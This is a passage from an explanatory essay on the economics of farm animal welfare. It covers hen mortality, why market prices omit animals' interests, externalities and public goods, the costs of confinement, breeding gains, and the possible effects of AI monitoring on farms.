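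Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso (2021), in *Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems*, suspected that farmers' inexperience with cage-free housing explained much of the difference in mortality between caged and cage-free hens. They collected data on 6,040 flocks and about 176 million hens in 16 countries, adjusted the death rates to a common age of 60 weeks, and examined how they changed after 2000. Mortality fell by roughly 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year in indoor aviaries but did not change significantly in battery cages. Separate records from France and the Netherlands also showed a fall only in aviaries. In the five most recent data sources for each system, average mortality was between 3% and 5%, with no significant difference between caged and cage-free hens.

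The two studies conflict less than they seem. Weeks and colleagues' data came mostly from flocks with outdoor access, where predators kill some birds, while Schuck-Paim and colleagues studied indoor systems. The later study gives good evidence that aviaries improved as farmers gained experience, but weaker evidence that death rates are now equal, because a comparison with five sources per system could miss a modest difference. Workers may also overlook dead birds more easily in an aviary, and the study had no data from China, India, Brazil or Mexico. Two of its three authors devised the Welfare Footprint method, so the mortality result and the pain totals come partly from the same people.

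Even a reliable death rate is a poor measure of how well hens live. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that a sick hen in a cage can survive longer because food and water are within reach, and she may suffer longer as a result. A predator, by contrast, may kill a healthy hen.

The number of deaths also depends on how many hens farmers keep. In *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production*, Martinic, Magrin and colleagues (2026) warn that rules on cages could require larger flocks to meet the demand for eggs. More hens could then die even if each hen's risk of dying stayed the same.

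## Why prices leave out the animals' interests

A hen that pushes a heavy door to reach a nest shows how much she wants one, but eggs would cost the same if she had no interest in nests at all. The usual explanation has four steps:

1. A market price adds up what people will pay and what they will accept, so a wish counts in proportion to the money or property behind it.
2. Farmed animals own nothing, so they make no bids.
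3. Their interests can therefore affect how farmers keep them in only three ways: through productivity, when a better-kept animal yields more; through human concern, when people give something up for the animal's sake; and through law.
4. None of these three follows the animals' welfare closely.

If all four claims are true, a market can meet every standard economists set for it and still leave the animals miserable. The claims are broadly right, but each needs some qualification.

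### Bids weighted by money

Suppose a farmer can fill a barn with either caged or cage-free hens, at the same cost. Ninety poor households would each pay him $1 a week for ordinary eggs, and ten rich households would each pay $10 a week for cage-free ones. The rich households offer $100 in total and the poor ones $90, so he keeps cage-free hens, although nine in ten households wanted the other eggs. The hens benefit, but only because the rich households happen to prefer cage-free eggs. How much the hens themselves want to be out of cages doesn't affect his choice.

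Prices also depend on what sellers refuse. A slaughterhouse worker can turn down an unpleasant job until the wage rises, so the price of chicken reflects some of her discomfort, but only the discomfort she foresees. Boyle (2008), in *The Dog That Doesn’t Bark*, points out that the psychological harm of slaughter work typically appears after some time, so employers don't pay for it. A chicken cannot hold out for better terms because it cannot withhold what the farmer wants.

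Prices don't fully reflect even human wishes. Bennett and Thompson's textbook chapter *Economics* gives the example of veal from calves kept in crates. People who eat veal influence its price by how much they buy. Someone who is distressed by the crates but has never eaten veal cannot buy any less of it, so her distress has no effect on the price.

### What an animal could trade

Pigs, like hens, will work for what they want. In an experiment by Matthews and Ladewig (1994), pigs pressed a plate with their noses to get food or time with another pig. When each reward required more presses, the pigs took almost as much food as before (an elasticity of −0.02) but spent less time with the other pig (−0.49).

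In *Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare*, Lusk and Norwood (2011) use such trade-offs to define an animal's willingness to pay. They multiply the amount of corn a pig would give up for another square metre of pen by the price of corn. If the pig would give up 10 kg and corn cost 20 cents a kilogram, its willingness to pay would be $2. But the corn belongs to the farmer, so the pig cannot trade it for space, and the farmer has no reason to make the swap for the pig unless he gains by it.

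In *Does trade with animals remedy market failure?* (2005), an extract on his blog Marginal Revolution from a paper he was writing, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that dogs come close to trading with people. A dog need not understand the bargain, because breeding has disposed it to be loyal, which works much like a promise of good behaviour, and people treat it well in return. The owner of a pampered dog wants something that only a contented dog can provide.

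Most farm animals cannot do the same. Pigs and hens have few ways to show they would make good pets, and households have room for only so many animals, even if the animals cost nothing. A factory farm's owner already takes the maximum yield and has little use for an animal's cooperation. Cowen concludes that even if animals can trade, "often they have nothing to offer."

A laying hen produces something valuable every day or so, but she does not own it. If a law gave each hen a tenth of her eggs and appointed a trustee to sell them, a hen that laid 300 eggs a year would earn $3 at 10 cents an egg. If a place in an aviary cost a farmer $2.50 a year more to provide than a place in a cage, the trustee could offer the full $3 in extra rent, and farmers would have a reason to build aviaries. This would be true even if people cared no more about hens, the hens laid no more eggs, and the law did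 not mention housing.

The change would cost the farmer $2.50, because the farmer would lose $3 worth of eggs, get the $3 back as rent and spend $2.50 of it on better housing. The hen would be secure only while she laid eggs, since she would have no income afterward. A male chick would never have any. A broiler that owned a tenth of its own meat couldn't collect its share until it was slaughtered. Purchasing power would therefore help some farmed animals a great deal and others not at all, depending on whether they produce anything while alive.

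### Productivity, concern and law

Animals own no property, so they depend on the other three routes. Productivity gives them some protection, since a farmer loses money on hens that starve or die of disease. But *Animal Welfare Economics* (Lusk and Norwood, 2011) explains that his profit comes from the whole shed rather than from each bird, so crowding can raise his profit even when it makes every hen lay fewer eggs.

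An animal's productivity protects it better when the individual animal is worth a lot. A good racehorse can cost as much as a house, so its owner pays for vets, grooms and careful feeding. A broiler sells for a few dollars, and a farmer who called a vet for one lame bird would spend more than the bird was worth. Even the racehorse mainly gets the care that keeps it fast. It may spend most of the day alone in a stall, and when it stops winning, its comfort depends on whether somebody is fond of it.

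Human concern can help animals that earn nothing, but it depends on what people know and what appeals to them. Many dog owners love breeds that struggle to breathe because earlier buyers liked flat faces. In Lusk and Norwood's surveys, most consumers believed that far more farm animals lived in free-range conditions than actually did. Acting on strong feelings can also make things worse for animals. Bennett and Thompson report that a US ban on horse slaughter arguably led some owners to abandon unwanted horses and others to send them on long journeys to slaughterhouses in Canada and Mexico. An economist who measured only how people felt about the ban could have missed this harm.

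Law can protect animals whose owners don't care about them, but people make the laws and animals don't vote. Lusk and Norwood doubt that actual policies will respond to any species except the one with political power. Enforcement is another weakness. Boyle reported in 2008 that New Zealand's Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry had five inspectors to enforce animal welfare law on farms, or one for every 10 million animals, and that the minister openly admitted to having more pressing priorities.

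Law therefore depends largely on human concern, though it also binds people who don't share it. Animals' two basic sources of protection are what makes money for their owners and what people care about. Each rules out some kinds of bad treatment, but neither gives anyone a steady reason to keep improving an animal's life until the next improvement would cost more than it is worth to the animal. Prices give sellers roughly that kind of reason to serve a person with money.

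### What "efficient" means without a budget

Economists' main formal argument for competitive markets is the first welfare theorem. The theorem is that if everything people care about has a price and nobody can move prices alone, trading leads to an **efficient** outcome, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off.

Suppose some other way of using the economy's resources would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. What Ann receives under this plan must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it already. What each of the others receives must cost at least as much as they had to spend, or they could have bought something they liked better. So at market prices the plan costs more than everyone's combined income. But that income already equals the value of everything on sale, and firms seeking profit have already chosen the most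 valuable output they can produce, so the plan would need goods that do not exist.

Every step of the proof compares what a person receives with that person's budget. A hen has no budget, and she enters the proof only as a good that a farmer uses to make eggs. The theorem can therefore be correct and still have no bearing on whether she is better or worse off in a cage.

Counting the animal as a person with no income would not help her much. She could have whatever was free, such as air, but anything more would have to come from someone else, so an outcome in which she gets nothing more still counts as efficient. The same is true of a person with no income and nobody to support him, because efficiency rules out waste but doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum standard of living.

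Boyle quotes Frank's 2002 remark that the usual framework assigns "zero value to the welfare of any sentient life with no spending power." This describes the theorem accurately but is somewhat too harsh on applied economics. Economists who study farm policy do count an animal's suffering if people would pay to prevent it, although they still give the animal no weight of its own.

### Concern that goes unpriced

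Economists call it a market failure when a market does not reach an efficient outcome. Writers on farm animals use the term for two problems. The first is **unpriced concern**, where people care about the animals but prices do not fully reflect how much. The second is **uncounted losses**, where the animals suffer and the usual calculation of efficiency leaves their suffering out, even when prices fully reflect human concern.

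Most of the economic literature is about how prices fail to reflect people's concern for animals. Harvey and Hubbard (2013), for example, describe market failure as the inability of free markets to deliver the animal welfare that society demands. *Valuing Farm Animal Welfare in a Market Economy* (Ventin, 2020), a philosophy thesis on markets in the United Kingdom, lists four reasons this can happen: externalities, public good problems, buyers who know less than sellers, and shoppers who do not behave as the theory of competition assumes.

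Cowen (2006), in *Market failure for the treatment of animals*, models the externality with two sectors, one of which treats animals better than the other. The animals' value depends only on human demand. Some people dislike knowing that animals are in the worse sector, but its owners have no reason to take this into account, so a competitive market puts too many animals there. The best remedy in the model is to tax the worse sector and subsidize the better one.

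In a hypothetical example, a farmer earns $6 from a hen in a cage and $5 from a hen in an aviary. Each caged hen upsets animal lovers, who between them would pay $3 to have her moved. The farmer chooses the cage because he earns $1 more, although this costs the animal lovers $3. If the government taxes him $3 for each caged hen, he earns only $3 from the cage and switches to the aviary.

The tax works because it applies to how the farmer keeps the hen. Lusk and Norwood cite Cowen's warning that a general tax on meat would reduce the number of animals without necessarily improving their lives. Such a tax could also push animals into uses worse than meat production.

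Cowen's argument is hard for a conventional economist to dismiss because it gives the hen's own suffering no weight. It works only if enough animal lovers care strongly enough about how hens are treated. In principle, they could solve the problem themselves by paying the farmer $2 to use the aviary, which would leave both sides better off. Animal charities do something similar when they negotiate with restaurant chains. But the money is hard to collect because the treatment of hens is a public good.

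Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which farmers keep 1,000 hens in cages. Moving each hen to an aviary costs $3 a year. Each resident would pay up to $5 a year to see all the hens moved, so the change is worth $5,000 to the town and costs $3,000. But a resident who paid $3 to move one hen would get only a thousandth of her $5 benefit, or half a cent. Her neighbours would share a benefit worth nearly $5 and pay nothing. Each resident therefore keeps her money, and no hens move. If the town charged everyone $3, all the hens would move and each resident would be $2 better off.

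Some people pay anyway because they enjoy doing the right thing, a pleasure economists call a "warm glow". A resident who values that feeling at $3 will pay for a hen even though one hen makes almost no difference to the total. Lusk has proposed a separate market in which farmers earn credits for good welfare and can sell them to anyone. More people could then pay for better housing, including vegetarians who don't buy eggs. But if buying credits is voluntary, each buyer still pays the full cost of something that everyone else enjoys for free.

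### How much concern there is to price

Unlike the town's residents, real people don't all care equally. Lusk and Norwood recruited about 300 people in Dallas, Chicago and Wilmington, North Carolina, to bid in auctions for the treatment of animals. In the egg sessions, they explained how housing affects hens, then asked each person to bid for moving 1, 100 or 1,000 hens from cages to an aviary with outdoor access. The bidders would never eat the eggs, so they had no reason to pay for better taste or safer food.

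At the end of each session, the researchers picked one bidder and one of the three group sizes at random and compared the bid with a secret price. If the bid was higher, the bidder paid the secret price and the hens were moved out of their cages. If it was lower, nobody paid and the hens stayed where they were. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the change is worth to them, because they could miss a good bargain by bidding less or pay too much by bidding more.

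The average bid for 1,000 hens was $57.18, but the median was $2, and 29% of people bid nothing. Only 8% bid more than the average, and the highest bid was $3,719. Excluding that 8% lowers the average to $4.92.

If the town had the same spread of values, moving its hens would be worth about $57,000, nineteen times the cost. But at least half the residents would value the change at $2 or less, so a charge of $3 each would leave them worse off, and they could vote it down. The free-rider problem is therefore only part of the difficulty, because most of the value belongs to a few people and a flat charge makes the others pay for it too.

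The very high bids also need some caution. With about 25 people in a session and three group sizes, each bid had roughly a 1 in 75 chance of costing the bidder money. Multiplied by the adult population, the average bid implies that Americans would pay $12.7 billion to move 1,000 hens, which is hard to believe when the country's entire egg output was worth about $7 billion. The small median bid and the many zero bids are easier to trust, since nobody had an obvious reason to understate their concern.

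Carlsson, Frykblom and Lagerkvist (2007), in *Farm Animal Welfare*, used a Swedish survey to test for unpriced concern more directly. They reasoned that someone who cares only about the eggs she buys should value a ban on battery cages no more than she values cage-free eggs for herself. If she also minds what other people buy, the ban should be worth more to her. They therefore compared how much extra people would pay for cage-free eggs while cages remained legal with how much extra they would pay under a ban. They could not show a market failure.

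*Farm Animal Welfare* (Lagerkvist, Frykblom and Carlsson 2003), the working paper of the same study, concludes that if researchers cannot show an external effect, the consumer is better off choosing how farmers produce her food. This conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. People who are bothered by others' purchases might still dislike a ban because it removes an option they may want later. The survey also asked about hypothetical choices, some of them unrealistic, since a shopper in a country with a ban never sees the banned product next to the permitted one.

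When other researchers repeated the test in Michigan with pork from sows in gestation crates, they again found no failure on average, but about 20% of the people seemed to mind what others bought, according to Lusk and Norwood's review. Lusk and Norwood take the Swedish, Michigan and auction results as a sign that free-riding is less of a problem in practice than in theory, which gives some support to labels over bans. The evidence suggests that most people are not much troubled by the eggs other people buy. It is less reassuring about the size of the failure, which economists measure in money rather than by the number of people concerned. A fifth of the population could have enough unpriced concern to outweigh the cost of better housing.

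### Losses that remain if nobody minds

The Swedish test could not have detected the hens' own losses, because its respondents were all people. If everyone in Sweden stopped caring about hens, the unpriced concern would disappear, but the hens would be no better off.

Some economists accept that prices leave out animals' interests. McInerney, who wrote one of the first economic treatments of farm animal welfare, argued in 1993 that animals are "no more than resources" in processes that benefit people, so effects on them matter only if people feel those effects. This is a nearly correct account of how markets behave, but a more doubtful rule for judging whether the results are good.

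Carlier and Treich (2020), in *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics*, imagine that more intelligent aliens conquer the Earth and farm humans for food, mostly in large production units, with some free-range humans sold at a higher price. The aliens' economists have refined ideas about fairness but apply them only to aliens. If the aliens were content with what they ate, these economists could run the Swedish test on them and find no market failure, but few human readers would accept that as evidence that the system worked well.

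Leaving hens out of an economic analysis amounts to giving their feelings a value of zero. A common objection to including them is that nobody can compare a hen's feelings with a person's on one scale. The comparison is difficult, but economists make doubtful comparisons between people too. Lusk and Norwood note that economists often treat a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor because correcting for the difference would complicate their models.

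Boyle makes that number visible. Economists usually judge a market by adding two gains: what buyers save by paying less than they would have been willing to pay, and what producers earn above the least they would have accepted. Boyle subtracts a third term:

True surplus = buyers' gain + producers' gain − α × animals' loss

The animals' loss is measured in money, and α is the weight given to it. Standard analysis sets α at 0, while someone who weighs equal interests equally would set it at 1.

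Suppose that buyers would pay $9.50 for the first crate of eggs and $1 less for each further crate, and that producers need $2.50 for the first and $1 more for each further one. They will trade four crates at $6 each, for a combined gain of $16. With α at 0, no other quantity does better. Now suppose each crate also causes the hens suffering valued at $2, and set α at 1. Four crates then yield $16 minus $8, or $8, while three yield $15 minus $6, or $9. The market now produces too many eggs, even though the buyers, the sellers and the competition between them are unchanged.

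Boyle argues that the best quantity is above zero however large the animals' loss, as long as it is finite. This follows from how he draws his diagram, in which the first unit does the animals almost no harm. If every crate instead does the same harm, producing none is best when the animals' loss is more than $7 per crate.

Lusk and Norwood show that adding people's unpriced concern for animals to the animals' own uncounted losses can mislead as a measure of the full cost of factory farming, because part of the human benefit from better treatment is pleasure at the animals' benefit. In their example, a policy costs people $150 and gives them $20 in selfish benefits, such as better-tasting food. The animals gain $100, and people get another $50 of satisfaction because they value each dollar of that gain at 50 cents. The benefits add up to $170, so the policy seems worth having.

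Under a second test that economists often apply, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Here people are $80 worse off. If they took the animals' entire gain, they would receive $100 but lose the $50 of satisfaction that depended on the animals being better off, so they would still be $30 worse off. However fond people are of animals, no transfer can make up for the cost unless people's selfish gain and the animals' own gain together exceed it.

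A second example, in Lusk and Norwood's other paper, contains a mistake. It uses invented figures for California's 2008 vote to ban battery cages. The ban costs people $75 million, hens gain $100 million, and people value each dollar of the hens' gain at 25 cents. Lusk and Norwood calculate that people would still lose $0.75 million if they took $99 million of the hens' gain. But they subtract the satisfaction people lose when the hens give up that money and leave out the $25 million of satisfaction people had already gained. Adding it puts people $24.25 million ahead, which fits the rule from the first example because the hens' gain is larger than the cost.

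Lusk and Norwood advise economists to include human sympathy for animals only when they do not count the animals directly. A utilitarian could object that the pleasure people take in a hen's better life is as real as any other pleasure, so both that pleasure and the hen's welfare belong in the total. The advice is still sensible for anyone who wants a policy that could leave both people and animals better off. It also makes the hens' own gain the more important figure to estimate, because human affection cannot substitute for that gain under this test.

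## Why confinement lowers costs

Prices don't reflect a hen's wish for more room, so farmers have no financial reason to heed it, and confining her lowers their costs in several ways. Some of the savings are obvious, such as those from fitting more hens into a building. Others, such as the feed saved by keeping a hen still, are smaller than people tend to assume.

### Where the savings come from

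*Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production* (Matthews and Sumner, 2015) gives the clearest breakdown. The Coalition for a Sustainable Egg Supply, a group of food companies, egg suppliers and researchers, paid for part of the work. One commercial farm kept two successive flocks in a conventional battery-cage house, an enriched-cage house and a cage-free aviary, using the same breed and bookkeeping in all three. The table shows average costs, which may not add up exactly because of rounding.

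| Cents per dozen eggs | Battery cage | Enriched cage | Aviary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 42.5 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Young hens | 14.8 | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| Labour | 1.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Energy and other running costs | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Buildings, equipment and land | 5.8 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
| Total | 67.0 | 75.6 | 91.3 |

Feed is by far the largest cost. An animal uses energy to keep warm, move about and run its organs before it can lay an egg or put on weight. A closed shed full of birds holds their body heat, and caged birds walk less. But feed for the aviary hens cost only 1.1 cents more per dozen eggs than feed for the battery hens, and feed for the hens in enriched cages cost slightly less. Confinement probably saves much more when compared with keeping a flock outdoors through a cold winter.

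Cages save labour because belts can bring the feed and carry away the eggs and manure. In an aviary, workers have to gather eggs that hens lay outside the nests and search a larger area for sick and dead birds. That work can increase as the flock ages.

Cages also fit more hens into a building because they stack. The battery house held almost 200,000 hens on eight tiers. It cost about $15 per hen to build and equip at 2011 prices, compared with about $32 for the enriched house and $39 for the aviary.

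Land made up less than 1% of the capital cost on this farm. It matters more where land is expensive or where the alternative is a single-floor barn. In *Estimating production costs and retail prices in different poultry housing systems*, Kato, Shimizuike and colleagues (2022) calculated the buildings and land that a farm with about 110,000 hens would need in Japan. Eight tiers of battery cages hold 67 hens per square metre of building, an aviary holds 34 and a barn holds 7.5. The caged flock fits in one building on 1.3 hectares, while the barn flock needs sixteen buildings and 6.9 hectares. Neither area includes the land used to grow feed.

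Confinement lowers some disease costs and raises others. A wire floor separates hens from their droppings, and closed walls keep out wild birds and predators. Crowding helps infections spread, so farmers rely on vaccines, drugs and strict hygiene. In Matthews and Sumner's study, 4.8% of the battery hens, 5.2% of the enriched-cage hens and 13.3% of the aviary hens died before the end of the laying period. Each death wasted the price of a young hen. Young hens for the aviary also cost more ($6.33 against $4.48) because they had to grow up in an aviary to learn to use one.

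Of the aviary's extra 24.3 cents per dozen, buildings and equipment account for 10.4, young hens for 7.3, labour for 5.5 and feed for 1.1. The comparison probably overstates the cost of housing alone. The battery house held four times as many hens as either of the others, so its managers' time cost less per egg. Matthews and Sumner also assumed that interest and depreciation together cost 10% of the investment a year. At 5%, the aviary's eggs cost 30% more than the battery cage's instead of 36%. The hens' breeding may also raise the aviary's costs. The Humane Society of the United States, a campaigning group, attributes much of the mortality in cage-free flocks to hens bred for cages. If so, fewer hens should die as farmers switch to breeds suited to aviaries.

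### From farmyard flocks to closed sheds

In *Broiler genetics and the future outlook*, Siegel (2023) writes that chicken meat was a by-product of egg farming until about a century ago. Most flocks were small. As late as 1940, 91% of Illinois farmers kept laying hens, in flocks averaging 91 birds.

Chickens need sunlight to make vitamin D, so chicks that spent the winter indoors developed rickets. In the 1920s, researchers found that cod-liver oil in the feed prevented this, which let farmers raise chicks year-round. Hybrid maize, tractors and later cheap fertilizer lowered the cost of grain, with some help from farm subsidies. Around 1950, researchers discovered that small doses of antibiotics made chicks grow faster. The drugs also helped crowded flocks survive infections.

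Feed dealers in the American South provided chicks and feed on credit under contracts and took payment when the birds were sold, so a farmer with little cash could fill a large shed. Some of these dealers grew into integrators.

According to Purdue Extension's *Cage-free Egg Production*, as flocks grew to hundreds of hens, they took more labour to feed, protect and clean up after, so farmers adopted cages to save work and manage the hens' health and nutrition. By the 1960s, most eggs in American grocery shops came from caged hens.

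Commercial hens also lay more eggs than they used to, around 300 a year now compared with about 80 in 1900, according to Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens?* A hen has to eat to stay alive whether or not she lays, so laying more eggs reduces the feed needed per egg.

### What breeding added

Chickens are easy to breed for profit because they reproduce quickly. According to the University of Alberta, a female typically has 120 offspring a year and a male close to 1,000, while a cow may have one calf. Breeders can therefore pick the best few birds from a very large number in every generation. In 1945, a contest called Chicken of Tomorrow began in the United States to find better meat birds, and breeders crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial hybrids. Since the 1950s, the time a broiler takes to reach market weight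 has fallen from 10–12 weeks to 5–6, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*.

Better feed and housing could explain some of that change. To isolate the effect of breeding, a team led by Martin Zuidhof at the University of Alberta raised three strains of chicken side by side in a study published in 2014. The university keeps two of the strains without selective breeding, one since 1957 and the other since 1978. The third was a commercial strain from 2005. The team raised 180 chicks of each strain on the same kind of modern feed for 56 days.

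| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of weight gained, to day 42 | Feed per kg of breast meat, days 22–56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 kg | 28.2 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 kg | 9.4 kg |

The newest birds saved feed mainly because they reached a given weight sooner. By the team's equation, a 2 kg chicken needs about 330 kilocalories a day, or roughly 100 g of feed, just to maintain its weight. The 1957 birds also spilled a lot of their feed, so the table somewhat exaggerates how much they needed.

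All the birds in this experiment had far more room than commercial broilers, so crowding played no part in the gains. On a real farm, fast growth and dense housing reinforce each other because a fast-growing bird frees its place in the shed sooner. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* describes an earlier comparison in which a 2001 broiler reached 1.8 kg in 32 days, while a bird from a 1957 line took more than 100. If cleaning takes ten days between batches, a shed can produce almost nine batches a year of the newer bird but about three of the older one.

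### McInerney's curve

A farmer who starts feeding and sheltering a wild animal makes it better off and more productive. *Animal welfare, ethics, economics and productivity* (McInerney, 2002) describes what happens next with a curve that plots an animal's welfare, as people perceive it, against its productivity.

The curve starts at point A, where nobody is trying to get anything from the animal. Food, shelter, medicine and protection from predators raise both welfare and productivity until the curve peaks at point B. After B, farmers can still get more from the animal, but only by making its life worse. The curve falls slowly at first and then steeply towards C, where animals are too stressed to survive. A legal minimum, D, stops farmers short of C. People who want the cheapest possible food would choose D, but McInerney expects most people to prefer a point E between B and D.

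*In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?* (McInerney, 2016) gives one reason farming moves past B. The animals' welfare is a "free good" to the farmer, as clean air is to a factory owner, so he uses too much of it.

If the last gains in productivity harm the animals most, as the curve implies, the first steps back should help them a great deal at little expense. McInerney assumed the curve's shape rather than measuring it, but data on hens give it some support. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates that moving hens from battery cages to enriched cages prevents as much disabling pain as moving them to aviaries. In Matthews and Sumner's study, the switch to enriched cages added 8.6 cents to the cost of a dozen eggs. Moving hens from enriched cages to aviaries reduces only milder pain and adds another 15.7 cents.

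The hens in enriched cages each laid about 3% more eggs than the battery hens, but their eggs cost 13% more. A farmer chooses the battery cage because it produces more eggs for each dollar he spends, so productivity on this curve cannot simply mean output per animal.

### Profit per cage, not per hen

Lusk and Norwood use an invented formula to show how a hen's laying might depend on her space in square inches:

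Eggs per hen per year = 4.667 × space − 0.01556 × space²

A hen lays the most eggs, 350, when she has 150 square inches of space. The table applies this formula to a cage of 480 square inches, the size of the battery cages in Matthews and Sumner's study. Eggs sell for 10 cents each, as in Lusk and Norwood's example, and each hen costs $16 a year, roughly what the battery house spent on her feed, purchase and care.

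| Hens in cage | Square inches per hen | Eggs per hen | Eggs per cage | Profit per cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 348 | 1,045 | $56.50 |
| 4 | 120 | 336 | 1,344 | $70.40 |
| 5 | 96 | 305 | 1,523 | $72.30 |
| 6 | 80 | 274 | 1,643 | $68.30 |

With a fifth hen in the cage, each hen lays 31 fewer eggs, but the cage yields 179 more in total. At 10 cents each, those eggs are worth $17.90, and the hen costs $16, so the farmer adds her. A sixth hen would bring in only $12 of extra eggs, so he stops at five. If eggs sold for 20 cents each, he would make the most profit with seven hens.

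The same reasoning holds for other numbers as long as the cage is already there and a hen with ideal space earns more than she costs. When a hen is near her best output, losing a few square inches barely affects how much she lays, so one more hen adds almost a full hen's worth of eggs. Any profitable farmer therefore has a reason to crowd hens beyond the point where each lays the most. He could build more cages instead, but that also costs money, so he still gives each hen less space than she needs to lay her best.

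Lusk and Norwood's own version is more extreme because they assume a hen costs only $1 a year. Their farmer makes the most profit with nearly two million hens in a barn where eggs per hen would peak at 333,000 hens. Each hen gets about 25 square inches, less than half the space of a caged hen in Japan, and lays 108 eggs. The example correctly shows that profit favors crowding, but it overstates how much. Real hens, though, seem to cope with crowding better than the formula predicts. Matthews and Sumner's battery hens had 80 square inches each and laid the equivalent of about 314 eggs a year, compared with the 274 predicted by the formula, which makes a sixth hen more profitable than the table suggests.

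### Do stressed animals lose money?

Many farmers would object that unhappy animals are bad for business. Lusk and Norwood quote a common version: "I can't make money if my animals aren't well cared for."

Dawkins (2016), in *Animal welfare and efficient farming*, makes a strong case that better welfare can increase farm profits. Farmers lose income when animals die, and an outbreak of tail-biting among pigs or feather-pecking among hens can be ruinous. Straw bedding can pay for itself by preventing foot disorders in dairy cows. Buyers pay less for chickens with burns on their legs, and ulcers lower the value of chicken feet, which sell well in East Asia. Gentler handling of pigs before slaughter improves the pork. Dawkins also suggests, more tentatively, that less stressed animals may resist disease better and need fewer antibiotics.

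Such losses explain why even a farmer with no sympathy for his animals pays for vaccines and ventilation. But a hen without a nest may lay just as many eggs, and a lame broiler that can still reach its feed may sell at full price. Dawkins acknowledges that broiler farmers earn more as they increase stocking density, even though lameness, bruising and scratching get worse.

Higher output per hen also doesn't always mean higher profit for the farm, as the objection assumes it does. In Lusk and Norwood's barn, welfare and eggs per hen are almost perfectly correlated (0.99), but the most profitable number of hens is still bad for both.

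Egg producers seem to see a trade-off between hen welfare and cost. *Egg producer attitudes and expectations regarding the transition to cage-free production* reports a survey of members of United Egg Producers, an American trade group. In the survey, 45% thought cage-free housing was best for animal welfare, more than chose cages. But 90% thought cages were better for keeping food affordable, and 83% for efficient production.

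Fast growth is not good evidence of health either, since lameness is common among fast-growing broilers. However, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* warns against assuming that rapid growth inevitably damages the heart and circulation.

### The cost gap today and the price in the shop

Caged hens now lay only slightly more eggs than cage-free hens. As of January 2026, American producers expected a caged hen to lay 295 eggs a year and a cage-free hen 284, a difference of about 4%. Coefficient Giving's *How will hen welfare be impacted by the transition to cage-free housing?* expects most American farmers who give up cages to choose aviaries, because these hold the most hens and appear to be the cheapest cage-free system.

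Kato and colleagues' estimates for new farms in Japan show a much wider gap in cost than in yield.

| | Battery cage | Enriched cage | Aviary | Barn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm price, yen per egg | 12.2 | 14.5 | 21.1 | 28.7 |
| Increase over battery cage | – | 19% | 73% | 136% |
| Shop price, yen per egg | 24.7 | 28.1 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| Increase over battery cage | – | 14% | 51% | 97% |

Housing explains only part of these differences. The battery hens were a different breed, and their owners forced them to moult, which makes hens stop laying temporarily. They laid for 490 days, compared with 380 for the aviary hens, so farmers replaced them less often. The barn figures are the least reliable, because Kato and colleagues surveyed only one barn house. Matthews and Sumner's 36% is a better estimate of how much an aviary adds to costs when the hens are the same, though it is over a decade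 old.

Slower-growing chickens cost more to raise because they eat more and occupy the shed for longer. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* models a bird that takes 56 days to reach 2.2 kg, compared with 34 or 35 for a current broiler, and needs 27% more feed energy. With ten days for cleaning between batches, a shed would produce about a third fewer of these birds a year. If feed made up two-thirds of a farm's costs and the shed a tenth, each bird would cost roughly 23% more to raise. The increase would be smaller for birds that grow at an intermediate speed.

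Better housing for sows should add little to the price of pork, because the cost is spread over the many pigs each sow produces. Suppose a place in a loose pen costs $50 a year more than a gestation crate, and the sow raises 25 pigs a year that yield 90 kg of pork each. The extra cost is then about 2 cents per kilogram. Loose housing for sows giving birth could cost more if fewer piglets survived in it.

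When farm costs rise, shop prices rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover slaughter, packing, transport and retailing. McInerney estimates that the farm's share averages about a quarter of the final price, so a 10% rise in farm costs would add 2.5% to the shop price. His argument is weaker for eggs, which need little processing. In Japan, the farm receives about half of the shop price of a battery egg.

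It also assumes that packers and shops don't raise their own charges. In Kato and colleagues' estimates, an aviary egg costs 9 yen more at the farm but 12.6 yen more in the shop, because the companies in between add to the increase. Even so, the extra cost is small for most households. The average person in Japan eats about 340 eggs a year, among the most in the world. Someone who bought all of them in shops would pay about 4,300 yen more a year for aviary eggs, or $32 at the 2022 exchange rate.

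### Sensors and AI on the farm

Farmers have begun to use cameras, microphones and ear tags to record their animals' movement, sound and temperature, and artificial intelligence to check the recordings for signs of illness. Treating an animal on the first day of an illness reduces both its suffering and the farmer's losses. Dawkins hopes that such technology, along with better breeding, will reduce the conflict between welfare and efficiency.

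Philosophers Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch, in *The dangers of AI farming*, take this argument seriously but expect the technology to favour the worst housing. In a shed with cages stacked four high, workers must climb to inspect the top tier while breathing air full of ammonia. Automatic monitoring saves more there than in a barn where a worker can walk among the birds, and makers of stacked cages already advertise it. Each caged bird might then be better off than before, but the average farmed bird might be worse off because more farmers would choose cages.

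The same thing could happen with crowding, as the hens-per-cage example shows. Five hens were the most profitable number because a sixth lowered the others' laying too much. If monitoring caught enough disease to let hens in a six-hen cage lay eight more eggs each, but made no difference to less crowded hens, adding the sixth would become profitable, provided the equipment cost very little. The farmer's hens would be healthier than those of other farmers with six to a cage, but he would also keep more of them in the same space.

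Most farms are unlikely to give each animal personal care. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch point out that broilers die within six weeks, so software will probably track the average of a flock. Tracking individual dairy cows may make more sense because they live for years. Companies can also choose what their systems detect, and could make alarms very sensitive to bird flu, which can destroy their profits, but much less sensitive to broken breastbones in hens, which cost them little.

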